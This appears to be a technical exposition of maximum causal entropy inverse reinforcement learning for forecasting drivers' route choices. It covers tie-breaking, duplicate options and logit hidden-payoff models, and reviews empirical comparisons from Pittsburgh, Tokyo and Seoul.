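The weights can be ambiguous even when the policy is not. For example, if the forecaster records distance in both miles and kilometres, many pairs of weights for the two features give the same forecast.

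### Breaking ties and giving up reward

So far the data have set the balance between reward and randomness. It is also possible to start from a known reward and choose the policy that maximises

expected reward + τ × causal entropy,

where τ is the temperature. The soft Bellman recursion still applies, with every reward and value divided by τ. For any positive temperature, exactly one policy is best, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call it soft-optimal. If γ is below 1, repeating the recursion leads to the same values from any starting guess, because each round shrinks the difference between two guesses by at least the factor γ. The exponential rule then turns those values into a single set of action probabilities, even where two actions tie.

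At a positive temperature, the policy gives up some reward for randomness. With τ = 1, the driver waits for the customer with probability 0.378 and earns 0.81 on average, although the sure fare pays 1. With τ = 0.1, the probability of waiting falls to 0.007. As τ approaches zero, this probability also approaches zero, and entropy affects only the choice between exactly tied actions.

These uses of entropy suit different demonstrators. If the demonstrator is always optimal, the zero-temperature limit chooses among the optimal policies without predicting a mistake. But that limit gives waiting zero probability, so if the driver waits even once, the forecast has an infinite log-loss. Forecasting human behaviour therefore usually requires a positive temperature.

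In finite problems, the limit is also a single policy, as Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. It need not treat tied actions equally. In the first taxi example, with hourly earnings of 1 at the station and 2 at the airport and a discount factor of one half, staying at the station and leaving it were tied. As the temperature falls to zero, the probability of leaving approaches 0.382 rather than one half. A driver who stays will face the same free choice an hour later, while a driver who leaves will have only one optimal action from then on. Staying therefore offers more entropy in future. If W is the entropy still to come at the station, then

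W = ln(e^(W/2) + 1), which gives W = 0.962.

Tossing a coin every hour would produce only 0.924.

In a three-state example from Jhaveri and colleagues, this effect gives almost all the probability to one of two tied actions. They also offer a way to treat tied actions equally, which is to calculate the values at a much lower temperature than the one used to choose actions, so that differences in future entropy no longer matter. In the taxi example, this gives a probability of one half. "The most random optimal policy" can therefore mean the most random over the whole future or the most random in each state, and the two can give different forecasts.

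Under a constant reward, they agree if every state offers the same number of actions. With m actions everywhere, all states have the same value,

V = (c + τ ln m) / (1 − γ),

so no action leads anywhere better than another and each has probability 1/m. This holds at any positive temperature and therefore also in the limit. At the roundabout with three exits, the entropy term singles out the uniform policy. If some states offer more actions than others, maximising causal entropy favours moves towards them.

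Under exact optimality, only constant rewards fit the driver who uses the three exits on 70%, 20% and 10% of trips, but the soft model allows others. With a separate feature for each exit, the rewards ln 0.7, ln 0.2 and ln 0.1 reproduce the frequencies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the more general fact that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for a reward equal to τ times the logarithm of its probabilities. Entropy alone therefore rules out none of these policies as forecasts. Entropy matters more when there are few features, because more policies then match the feature averages.

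### What the guarantee covers

The maximum entropy forecast limits the worst-case expected loss, but a forecaster who knew the driver's true route frequencies would do better. For the driver who splits trips evenly between the two shorter routes, that forecaster's expected loss would be 0.69 instead of 0.90, and for the driver who mixes the shortest and longest routes, it would be 0.56. A forecaster who has good reason to expect one of these habits should not use the maximum entropy forecast.

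*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the policy with maximum causal entropy as "the least biased explanation of the data". The theorem supports a narrower claim. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise the maximum entropy principle, and they warn that minimising the worst case has its own problems. They also point out that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

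The guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. If the score is the share of correct guesses, "always 1 mile" is right at least half the time for every driver who averages 1.5 miles. No other guess can guarantee more, since a driver might split trips evenly between the two shorter routes. Grünwald and Dawid define a different entropy for each scoring rule, and ordinary entropy is the one for log-loss.

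The averages also have to be right. If the driver's true average is 1.7 miles but the forecaster's sample gave 1.5, the expected loss is 1.07 instead of 0.90.

The theorem justifies 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 as a hedge for a forecaster who knows only the average. It is not evidence that people randomise in this way, because its proof uses no facts about drivers. It would give the same probabilities for a loaded die with faces 1, 2 and 3 and an average of 1.5. Gleave and Toyer describe the model differently, as a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, so that poor choices count as random mistakes. This description is a claim about behaviour, and only recorded choices can test it.

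The difference matters once the city opens the 1.2-mile route. The theorem covers drivers who average 1.5 miles on the old roads, but nobody has observed their average with the new route available. Suppose the driver who splits trips evenly takes the 2-mile route only when the 1-mile route is jammed. If the new route stays clear, this driver may use it for half of all trips. A driver who alternates between the shortest and longest routes out of habit may never use it. The model forecasts that each will use it for 34% of trips, because both have the same average on the old roads.

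## Other rules for dividing probability among equal options

On a road network where every turn succeeds, the maximum entropy forecast gives equally good routes equal probability. A forecaster can instead give equal probability to equally good options at each junction. Both rules are even-handed, but they can give different forecasts on the same map.

### Counting routes or splitting at each junction

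Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first fork, one road is route 3, and the other leads to a second fork where routes 1 and 2 separate. Maximum entropy gives each whole route a probability of 1/3. Splitting equally at each fork gives 1/2 to route 3 and 1/4 to each of the others. Splitting at forks also makes the forecast depend on the direction of travel. If the three routes reach B by separate roads, a driver returning from B to A chooses among all three at once, so each gets 1/3.

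The forecast of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 comes from an action-based model, the exponential rule of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Under this rule, an action's probability is proportional to exp Q*. On a road map, Q* is the reward of the best route that remains after the turn. Both roads out of A have the same Q*, because Q* does not depend on how many good routes lie ahead. The values used by the soft-optimal policy do depend on that number. The value of the road to the second fork is ln 2 higher than that of route 3, and exp(ln 2) = 2, so the driver takes that road twice as often as route 3.

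The action-based model can make a worse route the most likely. If the reward of route 3 is 0.5 lower than that of the other two routes, the model still gives route 3 a probability of 0.38 and each better route 0.31, because the better routes share the probability left after the first fork. Counting routes gives route 3 a probability of 0.23 and each of the others 0.38. Ziebart and colleagues criticize the action-based model for this problem, which they call label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences.

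The two rules differ more on larger maps. On the four-by-four grid, counting routes gives each of the 20 shortest paths a probability of 1/20. If the driver instead chooses each move with probability 1/2 wherever two moves tie, the path along the bottom and up the right-hand side has a probability of 1/8, because it has only three ties. A staircase path through the middle has five ties, so its probability is 1/32.

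### The first action on the list

Ordinary planning software often gives all the probability to one action. It computes the value of each action and returns one with the largest value. When several values tie for the largest, the argmax function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, returns the position of the first.

On the grid, a programmer who lists "right" before "up" therefore gets the path along the bottom and up the right-hand side, while one who lists "up" first gets the path up the left-hand side and along the top. Either way, one of 20 equally good paths gets probability 1, although nothing in the reward or the record favours it.

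At the roundabout with a constant reward, such a program always predicts the first exit in its list. Two researchers could test the same method on the driver who takes the exits on 70%, 20% and 10% of trips, and one could report an accuracy of 70% and the other 10% because they listed the exits in different orders.

Rounding can also break a tie. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so a program that picks the shortest route will choose a single road of length 0.3 over two legs of length 0.1 and 0.2, whatever order the routes are listed in. A programmer can treat nearly equal values as tied, but then needs a rule for choosing among them.

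### One road listed as two

Suppose roads A and B are equally good, so each gets a probability of 1/2. If a new map lists the two lanes of road B separately, there are three equally good options and road B gets 2/3, although nothing about the roads or the driver has changed. Splitting probability equally at each junction also gives road B 2/3 if the lanes divide at the first junction, but 1/2 if they divide further on.

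Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem, after an example in which a traveller seems to become more likely to take the bus when half the buses get a new colour. Gérard Debreu raised the difficulty in 1960 against Luce's choice axiom, which says that the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available. The exponential rule obeys that axiom, so the objection applies to it too.

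Duplicates also distort the inferred reward. If the driver takes each road half the time, a model with three options can reproduce this only by giving each lane of road B a reward ln 2 (about 0.69) lower than road A's. The driver then seems to dislike road B. An analyst who uses that reward on a map that lists road B once will predict that the driver takes road B on only a third of trips.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the problem on people. They asked online participants to choose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns. The exponential rule predicted that the share going left would fall to

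0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525) = 0.23.

In fact, 41% went left. Predicting 23% gives a log-loss of about 0.75 on these choices, which is worse than a coin toss. The group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be between about 25% and 56%. This range counts against treating the three routes on the right as separate options, but it is too wide to show exactly how people group them.

Bobu and colleagues' own model divides the weight of each path, exp(reward), by a measure of how many similar paths there are. The three routes on the right then together carry about as much weight as one route, so the forecast stays at 47.5%. The analyst has to decide which features make paths similar, and these may include features that do not affect the reward, such as which side of the obstacle a path passes. The participants also favoured one of the three routes on the right over the other two,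 which neither model predicted.

Route-choice researchers have worked on overlapping roads for longer. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes one model that needs no list of routes. It spreads a driver's probability over the road network as a flow, and subtracts a penalty that grows faster than the flow on each road. Take a simple version in which the penalty is the length of each road times the square of its flow, and let routes 1 and 2 in the A-to-B example share a fraction s of their length. Minimising the penalty then gives each of them a probability of

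1 / (3 + s).

If routes 1 and 2 share no road, each gets a probability of 1/3, as in counting routes. As the shared part approaches their whole length, the probability of each approaches 1/4, as in splitting at each fork. If they share half their length, they get 0.29 each and route 3 gets 0.43.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A more general remedy is to write down in advance how a driver with no preference would behave. Call this reference policy ρ. Relative entropy measures how far a policy π departs from it in a given state:

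D(π, ρ) = Σ π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / ρ(a | s)].

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The forecaster chooses the policy that maximises expected reward minus τ times the expected discounted relative entropy. The solution is

π(a | s) = ρ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ ρ(b | s) exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

Under a constant reward, all the Q-values are equal, the exponentials cancel, and the forecast is the reference policy. This holds even if some states offer more actions than others, so the model, unlike plain causal entropy, does not assign extra probability to moves towards those states.

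A reference distribution that assigns 1/2 to road A and 1/4 to each lane of road B solves the duplicate problem. In the A-to-B example, assigning 1/2 to each road out of A gives the three routes probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while assigning 2/3 to the shared road gives each route 1/3. The two counting rules are therefore two choices of reference distribution.

Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, point out that plain entropy corresponds to a uniform reference, and that any other reference is equivalent to plain entropy with τ ln ρ(a | s) added to the reward of each action. At the roundabout, if τ is 1, a constant reward with the driver's own frequencies as the reference therefore gives the same forecast as plain entropy with the logarithms of those frequencies as rewards. An observer cannot tell from the driver's choices how much to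 attribute to the reference and how much to the reward.

The forecaster could take the reference from other drivers' records. If other drivers leave by the left, middle and right exits on 60%, 30% and 10% of trips, using those shares as the forecast gives a log-loss of 0.83 for the 70-20-10 driver, compared with 1.10 for the uniform forecast and 0.80 for the best possible one. The improvement over the uniform forecast comes entirely from the reference, because the reward is constant. However, if no recorded driver has gone right, ρ is zero for that exit, and no finite reward can raise its forecast probability above zero.

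Often there is no such record. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) objects that an earlier method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, requires a baseline policy that analysts generally do not know.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive the reference from the agent's own beliefs. Their agent does not know the payoffs and can learn about them at a cost, which is λ times the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The agent's best strategy is to choose option i with probability

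P(i) = P₀(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ P₀(j) exp(v(j)/λ),

where v(i) is the option's true payoff and P₀(i) is how often the agent expects to choose it before learning anything. P₀ plays the part of the reference policy. It is uniform if the agent has no way of telling the options apart in advance, and the formula then reduces to the ordinary exponential rule.

One of their examples is a traveller who can take a train, a red bus or a blue bus. Suppose the train is always worth ½, and the traveller knows that the buses are equally fast. Both buses are worth 1 on half of all days and 0 on the other half. The best strategy is to take a bus half the time overall, whatever the cost of information. If λ is ½, the traveller takes a bus on 73% of the days when the buses are worth 1. The ordinary exponential rule, counting the buses separately, would give 84%.

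But the theory does not predict which bus the agent will take. Matějka and McKay note that when two actions always have the same payoff, the agent can move probability between them arbitrarily. The tie between the buses remains, though it no longer affects the forecast of bus against train. P₀ also depends on the agent's expectations, so a reference measured in one city may be wrong in another where the buses have a better reputation. Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular, which cannot happen if the reference is fixed.

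### Payoffs the observer cannot see

Economists usually explain varied choices with dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the single best action but the observer cannot see some of the payoffs. For example, the driver may need petrol this morning, or the sun may be low on the road to the left. The total reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), where the driver knows ε(a) when choosing but the observer knows only its distribution. If that distribution is continuous, the probability that two actions tie exactly is zero.

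Rawat and Rust trace the approach to McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) applied it to vehicles detected by 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil. They argue that drivers do not choose their routes at random.

Under a constant reward, the visible payoffs of the three exits at the roundabout still tie, but the driver takes whichever exit has the highest hidden payoff that day. If the three hidden payoffs are independent and have the same distribution, each is the highest a third of the time. The uniform forecast then follows from an assumption about payoffs the observer cannot see, and a different assumption would give a different forecast.

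### Deriving the exponential rule

The standard choice for the hidden payoffs is the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value, distribution. The probability that a Gumbel variable is at most x is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out how this leads to the exponential rule, which economists call the multinomial logit. Let Q(a) be the value of action a without its hidden payoff, and let S be the sum of exp Q(b) over all the actions. Action a wins with a total of about x if its own total is there and every other total is lower. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others gives

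e^(Q(a)) e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)).

The product is this simple because multiplying Gumbel probabilities adds up the terms in their exponents. To get the probability that action a wins at any level, we integrate over all x. Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of e^(Q(a)) exp(−Su) from zero to infinity, which is

P(a) = e^(Q(a)) / S.

The same multiplication shows that the highest total also has a Gumbel distribution, with a mean of ln S plus a constant of about 0.577. Shifting the hidden payoffs so that they average zero removes the constant. A driver who is about to see a new set of hidden payoffs therefore expects to get V = ln Σ exp Q from the next state. This is the soft Bellman recursion at a temperature of 1, so the logit forecast is the soft-optimal policy. If the hidden payoffs are spread σ times as widely, the temperature is σ.

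Kang proves that the two models have the same Q-values, the same policy and the same distribution over paths. Sanghvi and colleagues show that the methods for fitting them, Rust's method and maximum causal entropy, also follow the same gradient when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

In the economists' model, the policy's entropy is the average hidden payoff of the actions the driver chooses. When the driver takes an action with probability π(a | s), its hidden payoff averages −ln π(a | s), and averaging this over all trips gives the entropy. The exit taken on 10% of trips has an average hidden payoff of 2.30 on those trips, because the driver uses it only when it is unusually attractive. The exit taken on 70% of trips has an average of 0.36.

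This also explains the two forecasts for the routes from A to B. For a driver who expects new hidden payoffs at the second fork, the chance to take the better of two roads there is worth ln 2. The action-based model describes a driver who responds to hidden payoffs at the present junction but plans as if later junctions will have none.

### The same forecast with a different meaning

Records of states and actions cannot distinguish a driver who maximises hidden payoffs from one who values randomness for its own sake, because both models predict the same paths. Rawat and Rust find the second motive hard to justify, since it is unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy. Varied choices could also be mistakes, which is how Gleave and Toyer interpret them.

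The readings imply different losses for the driver when the options change. Suppose a driver uses two equally good roads half the time each, and the city closes one. If hidden payoffs explain the choices, the driver loses an average payoff of 0.69 per trip, because the driver can no longer take whichever road is better that day. If the driver was choosing carelessly between two identical roads, the driver loses nothing.

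They also differ on whether better data would help. If the driver is responding to the weather or a passenger's request, recording these would improve the forecast, and a complete record would make it certain, but no further measurement would help if the driver is in effect tossing a coin. A forecaster can check whether more data helps by adding a variable to the model and seeing whether the log-loss on new trips falls.

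### Hidden payoffs with other distributions

The Gumbel distribution is popular because it gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities. Normally distributed hidden payoffs are at least as natural, but Rawat and Rust note that they give no such formula, so the analyst has to approximate the probabilities numerically. The two distributions give similar probabilities when the options are close in value. If one of two roads is better by 1, the driver takes it with probability 0.73 under Gumbel payoffs and 0.71 under normal payoffs with the same variance.

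Gumbel and normal payoffs give very different probabilities for rare choices. If one road is better by 10, the driver takes the worse one about once in 22,000 trips under Gumbel payoffs, but less than once in 50 million under normal ones. A single such trip adds 10 to the log-loss of the Gumbel forecast and almost 18 to that of the normal forecast. If the hidden payoffs could not exceed some limit, a sufficiently bad road would have probability zero, and the log-loss would again be infinite if the driver took it.

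Another distribution can also deal with duplicates, because the hidden payoffs need not be independent. Two lanes of one road share their weather, traffic and views. Suppose road A and the two lanes of road B are equally good and have normal hidden payoffs with the same variance, and let the payoffs of the two lanes be correlated. The forecast then moves from one count to the other:

| Correlation between the lanes | Road A | Road B, both lanes |
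|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| 0.8 | 0.428 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At a correlation of 1, the lanes tie exactly every day, so the model predicts how often the driver takes road B but not which lane. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* describes versions of the logit model for large networks that allow hidden payoffs to be correlated. The analyst still has to decide which roads belong together, or estimate the grouping from how drivers switch when a road closes.

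The hidden payoffs of some options may also vary more than those of others. Mai and Jaillet consider a forecaster who knows only the mean and standard deviation of each hidden payoff, and who assumes the joint distribution that is most favourable to the agent. The entropy term then becomes

Σ σ(a) √(π(a | s)(1 − π(a | s))),

where σ(a) is the standard deviation for action a. If all three exits at the roundabout have the same standard deviation, a constant reward again gives the uniform forecast. If the right exit's is twice that of the others, the forecast is about 30% for the left exit, 30% for the middle and 40% for the right, even though all three have the same average payoff.

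## How the rules predicted recorded and simulated behaviour

When three routes from A to B have the same reward, counting routes gives route 3 a probability of 1/3, and splitting at each fork gives it 1/2. Because the rewards are equal, the forecasts have to be compared using drivers' choices. Counting routes has a log-loss of 1.10 whichever routes drivers take. The loss from splitting at forks falls as route 3's share of trips rises, and splitting becomes the better forecast when that share exceeds 41.5%.

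### Testing a rule on held-out choices

A forecaster can therefore treat a tie-breaking criterion as an assumption about people and test it. The usual test is to fit the reward to one part of the record, keep it fixed, and calculate the log-loss on the rest, called the held-out part. If drivers use the three routes equally often, counting routes has an average log-loss advantage of 0.057 per trip. About 130 held-out trips would typically put that advantage two standard errors above zero.

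Testing a model on the same trips used to fit it would overstate how well flexible models predict, because they can memorise those trips. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tried to predict a taxi's next turn by counting what drivers had done after the same sequence of roads. Matching a longer sequence fits the counted trips more closely, but on held-out trips the log-loss rose from 0.32 when they matched only the last road to 0.40 when they matched the last 100, because few past trips shared such a long history.

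The score depends on the whole model, including its features and fitted weights, so a good tie-breaking rule can score worse than another rule because the reward used with it is poor. The score also depends on the people and roads in the recorded data. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* treats held-out trips as evidence about prediction for the population, network and actions in the data, and requires other evidence, such as real interventions, before anyone claims to have recovered preferences.

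### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

In the original 2008 test, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS to track 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They matched the traces to a network of more than 300,000 road segments and split them at long stops into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, they fitted the models to a fifth of the remainder and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination.

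| Model | Distance shared with actual route | Trips matched to at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that its advantages are significant at the 1% level. Its lead over the action-based model's most likely path was about 190 of the 7,403 trips. The difference in log probability means that the maximum entropy model typically gave the actual route a probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-based model. This may not have been a held-out test, because the paper's text refers to paths in the training set, while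 the caption of its table refers to withheld paths.

Maximum margin planning has no log probability because it outputs only a route, without a probability. Treating that route as certain would make the log-loss infinite, since drivers often took a different one.

The table's ranking is weaker evidence about tie-breaking than it appears, because most of maximum entropy's advantage in matching routes came from better cost weights. On a map where every turn succeeds, the most likely path under maximum entropy is the path with the lowest cost. The methods in the last two rows therefore pick routes in the same way, and the 2.2-point gap between them comes from their different weights. The two action-based methods share their weights and differ only in how they pick a route, which changes the result by 0.4 points, or about 28 trips.

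The maximum entropy weights may be better because the rule behind them describes drivers better, because they are easier to find, or both. On a map like this one, the search for them has no local maxima below the best one, but Ziebart and colleagues warn that the action-based search may have several.

The log probabilities reflect both how each model divides probability among routes and the effect of the weights. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues also fitted the maximum entropy model within a limited class of reasonably good paths. If they used the same class for scoring, the model's probability was divided among fewer paths, which would have raised its score.

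### More features for the same drivers

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers but fitted the model to 80% of the trips instead of 20%. It also added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for each road segment. The main test covered 55,725 held-out decisions at junctions where the driver had a choice, with the destination known.

| Forecast of the next turn | Correct | Log-loss |
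|---|---|---|
| Random guess, excluding U-turns | 46.4% | 0.781 |
| Counting, by recent roads | 86.2% | 0.319 |
| Maximum entropy | 91.0% | 0.240 |
| Maximum entropy with time and traffic | 93.2% | 0.201 |

The comparison with counting shows why it helps to model drivers' reasons. When Ziebart and colleagues added the destination to a counting model by dividing the map into four million cells, the model's log-loss rose to 0.551 because too few trips ended in each cell. The maximum entropy model could use the exact destination because its weights apply to every trip.

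The last row shows that some of the drivers' apparent randomness was a response to circumstances. A small survey in the same paper also suggests this. The survey asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places in six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation, and 15 of the 21 changed routes when the situation changed.

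With the extra data and features, the model matched at least 90% of the route on 61.0% of held-out trips, compared with 52.98% in the first study. The two sets of test trips were probably about equally hard, because the fastest route met the same threshold on 44.0% of the new trips and 43.12% of the earlier ones. The rule for dividing probability did not change, and the gain of eight percentage points was about three times the earlier gap between maximum entropy and the action-based model.

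The results were less clear for predicting a destination from the first part of a trip. After a tenth of the trip, the maximum entropy model's best estimate was off by 6.7 km on average, against 7.7 km for Predestination, a model that assumes only that drivers take efficient routes. After 60% of the trip, Predestination was slightly more accurate, at 4.5 km against 4.7 km.

### Simulated pursuit

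The taxi study modelled roads without chance events. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy on simulated agents whose actions had uncertain outcomes.

One simulation put three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others, and its moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. No agent was ever captured, so they all kept moving. Some of the behaviour was surprisingly elaborate, such as when an agent fleeing a pursuer helped to corner a third agent that the pursuer preferred.

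The test compared maximum causal entropy with the path-based approximation from the taxi study, which treats chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them. The models were given information about how reliably each agent moved, but not about its preferences. For each of six settings, they learned from five runs of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth run. Maximum causal entropy consistently had lower perplexity, meaning that its probabilities fit the actions better.

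The simulated agents did not follow the maximum entropy formula. At each step, the program drew a planning horizon at random and took an optimal action for that horizon. When several actions were equally good, it chose among them with equal probability, so the simulation had its own tie-breaking rule. Such ties arise easily on a grid, where an agent chasing another diagonally can often move sideways or up first with equally good results.

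This rule probably did not favour either model, because both give equal probability to actions they value equally. The experiment is good evidence that a forecast should treat chance events as random, but it could not have shown that splitting ties equally was wrong. If the program had always taken the first tied action on its list, as ordinary planning software does, a forecast of one half for each of two tied moves would have had a loss of 0.69 every time, while a forecaster who knew the order of the list would have had a loss of zero.

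### Simulated repairs and a hovering helicopter

In another experiment from the same paper, a simulated mechanic worked on a vehicle that would not start. The mechanic could test a part to see whether it worked, or repair it. Each action cost the owner money, earned the mechanic a profit and took time, and the forecaster had to infer how much cost, profit and time each mattered.

Ziebart and colleagues simulated the mechanic's choices by calculating the value of each action under an optimal policy, adding normally distributed noise and choosing the action with the highest total. The comparison model ignored costs and profits and predicted each action in proportion to how often the mechanic had taken it before. Maximum causal entropy had fewer errors and lower perplexity, even with a tenth of the training data, and its error rate soon reached the limit set by the noise.

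This test was harder in one respect, because the data came from a different choice rule. The mechanic's noise was normally distributed, and the mechanic planned as if there would be no noise later, whereas maximum causal entropy makes neither assumption. But the counting model was a weak baseline for judging tie-breaking criteria. An action-based model with normally distributed noise would have been more informative, since that is how the program made its choices.

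The helicopter experiment measured control instead of prediction. The five noisy hovering runs were not optimal under any cost function, a situation in which maximum margin planning has trouble. Ziebart and colleagues inferred one cost function with maximum margin planning and another with maximum causal entropy, computed the optimal controller for each, and scored both controllers under the true cost. The maximum margin controller performed poorly, while the maximum causal entropy controller was always at least as good as the demonstrations and often better. A controller that hovers better than the demonstrator is useful for flying a helicopter, but it does not predict what the demonstrator will do.

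### Tokyo drivers in 2025

Plain maximum entropy models with a few features no longer perform best in recent comparisons, but some of the models that beat them use the same choice rule. Transport researchers call the soft-optimal policy on a road network recursive logit. Ma and Seo (2025), in *Incorporating Graph Neural Networks into Route Choice Models*, compared five versions of it on 547,222 vehicle trips in Tokyo. They trained the models on three weekdays, used a fourth to decide when to stop training, and tested them on a fifth, which had 117,246 trips.

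| Version | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Average probability of actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 4 | −173,419 | 0.526 |
| With a correction for overlapping routes | 5 | −163,370 | 0.547 |
| With a temperature that varies by road | 7 | −150,386 | 0.557 |
| With a neural network added to the reward | 7,158 | −64,134 | 0.756 |
| With a graph neural network added | 77,569 | −62,727 | 0.761 |

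The results table gives log-likelihoods without identifying which trips they cover. If they cover the test day, the average log-loss per trip was 1.48 for plain recursive logit, 1.28 with the varying temperature and 0.55 with the first neural network. Changing how the model divides probability therefore reduced the loss, but enriching the reward reduced it several times as much.

However, these two kinds of change are hard to separate because the neural term for one turn depends on the other turns available. Ma and Seo demonstrate this term's effect on a small invented network with four routes that take the same time. They assign 19, 14, 19 and 48 of 100 invented drivers to the four routes. Recursive logit with travel time as its only feature has to give each route 25%. The version with the graph neural network reproduces the invented shares exactly, and also the new shares after one road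 closes. Ma and Seo fitted the models to these choices, so the example shows what the models can represent but doesn't test how well they predict.

The example also shows why the Tokyo results are weak evidence for the entropy rule itself. A flexible enough reward can compensate for a wrong assumption about ties, as it did for the four invented routes. The Tokyo comparison also didn't include a model with an equally rich reward and a different choice rule.

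### Seoul drivers and Singapore residents

A model that predicts a single route performed best in a comparison in Seoul. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, assume that each driver takes the route with the lowest travel cost as that driver perceives it. A neural network predicts these perceived costs for each trip. They used 131,792 trips and held out a fifth of them. They measured overlap as the number of road links shared by the predicted and actual routes, divided by the number of distinct links in the two routes combined.

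| Model | Overlap, all test trips | Overlap, trips with varied routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path on perceived costs | 0.666 | 0.835 |
| Logit over ten candidate routes, with neural network | 0.533 | 0.729 |
| Flow with a penalty for concentration | 0.489 | 0.768 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.445 | 0.509 |
| Recursive logit | 0.422 | 0.482 |

The last column covers 3,668 trips between pairs of places where almost every recorded trip took a different route. The shortest-path model did best on these trips too, so it was not just repeating the most popular route.

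The comparison was uneven because the models used different inputs and were scored differently. The best-performing model used data on how each driver had accelerated and steered on earlier days and on the kinds of buildings near both ends of the trip, while recursive logit used only road attributes such as travel time, length and road class. For recursive logit and the adversarial model, Kim and colleagues drew thirty random routes and counted only the best match, which they describe as deliberately favourable. For the logit over ten candidates, they averaged the overlap across the routes, weighted by each route's probability.

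That average penalises a model for correctly spreading probability across routes. Suppose a driver uses two routes with no roads in common on 70% and 30% of trips. A model that gives those probabilities scores 0.58 on average, while one that puts all its probability on the more popular route scores 0.70. Log-loss, where lower is better, would rank them the other way round, with 0.61 for the first model and infinity for the second.

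Kim and colleagues state that their model does not estimate route probabilities. It can produce some variety in routes because it draws the perceived costs at random. For three travellers with the same start, destination and departure hour, 100 draws per traveller produced between one and three different routes. A forecast based on those draws would give every other route a probability of zero.

Kim and colleagues' model also needs a criterion for choosing among rewards, because doubling every perceived cost leaves the shortest path unchanged. They add a penalty that keeps the costs close to observed travel times. Removing it reduced the overlap on all test trips from 0.666 to 0.505, a larger drop than removing any of the model's inputs caused. The penalty therefore improved the predictions as well as making the costs readable.

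The evidence on daily activities is thinner. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, used a Singapore travel survey to model when people work, shop, travel or stay at home. The state includes the time of day, the current activity and how long it has lasted, and the reward also depends on personal details such as age and income. They report that an adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning improved prediction accuracy. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, such studies show that these models can predict behaviour, but not yet that the learned rewards would stay the same after a major change in land use, households or accessibility.

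## What stays unknown about the reward once the policy is fixed

In the soft-optimal model, the driver maximises reward plus a temperature τ times causal entropy. Each reward determines a single policy, but more than one reward can fit that policy. Once the city changes the road network, the forecast depends on which of the fitting rewards the forecaster uses.

### A reward for every choice of state values

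Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards produce a given soft-optimal policy. Their observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the temperature and the policy π, which gives every action a positive probability. For any choice of a number v(s) for each state, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its value function:

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

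This follows from the soft Bellman recursion. At temperature τ the policy is exp((Q − V)/τ), so Q(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s) + V(s). But Q(s, a) is also r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and solving for r gives the formula with V in place of v. To check that any v will do, put the formula back into the recursion. The soft maximum in each state is then

τ ln Σ exp((τ ln π(a | s) + v(s))/τ) = v(s) + τ ln Σ π(a | s) = v(s),

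because the probabilities add up to 1. The recursion has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function.

With n states and m actions, there are nm rewards to find. The policy gives only n(m − 1) independent numbers, because its probabilities sum to 1 in each state. The n missing numbers are the state values. Changing them changes the reward by potential shaping, so the policy determines the reward only up to such shaping.

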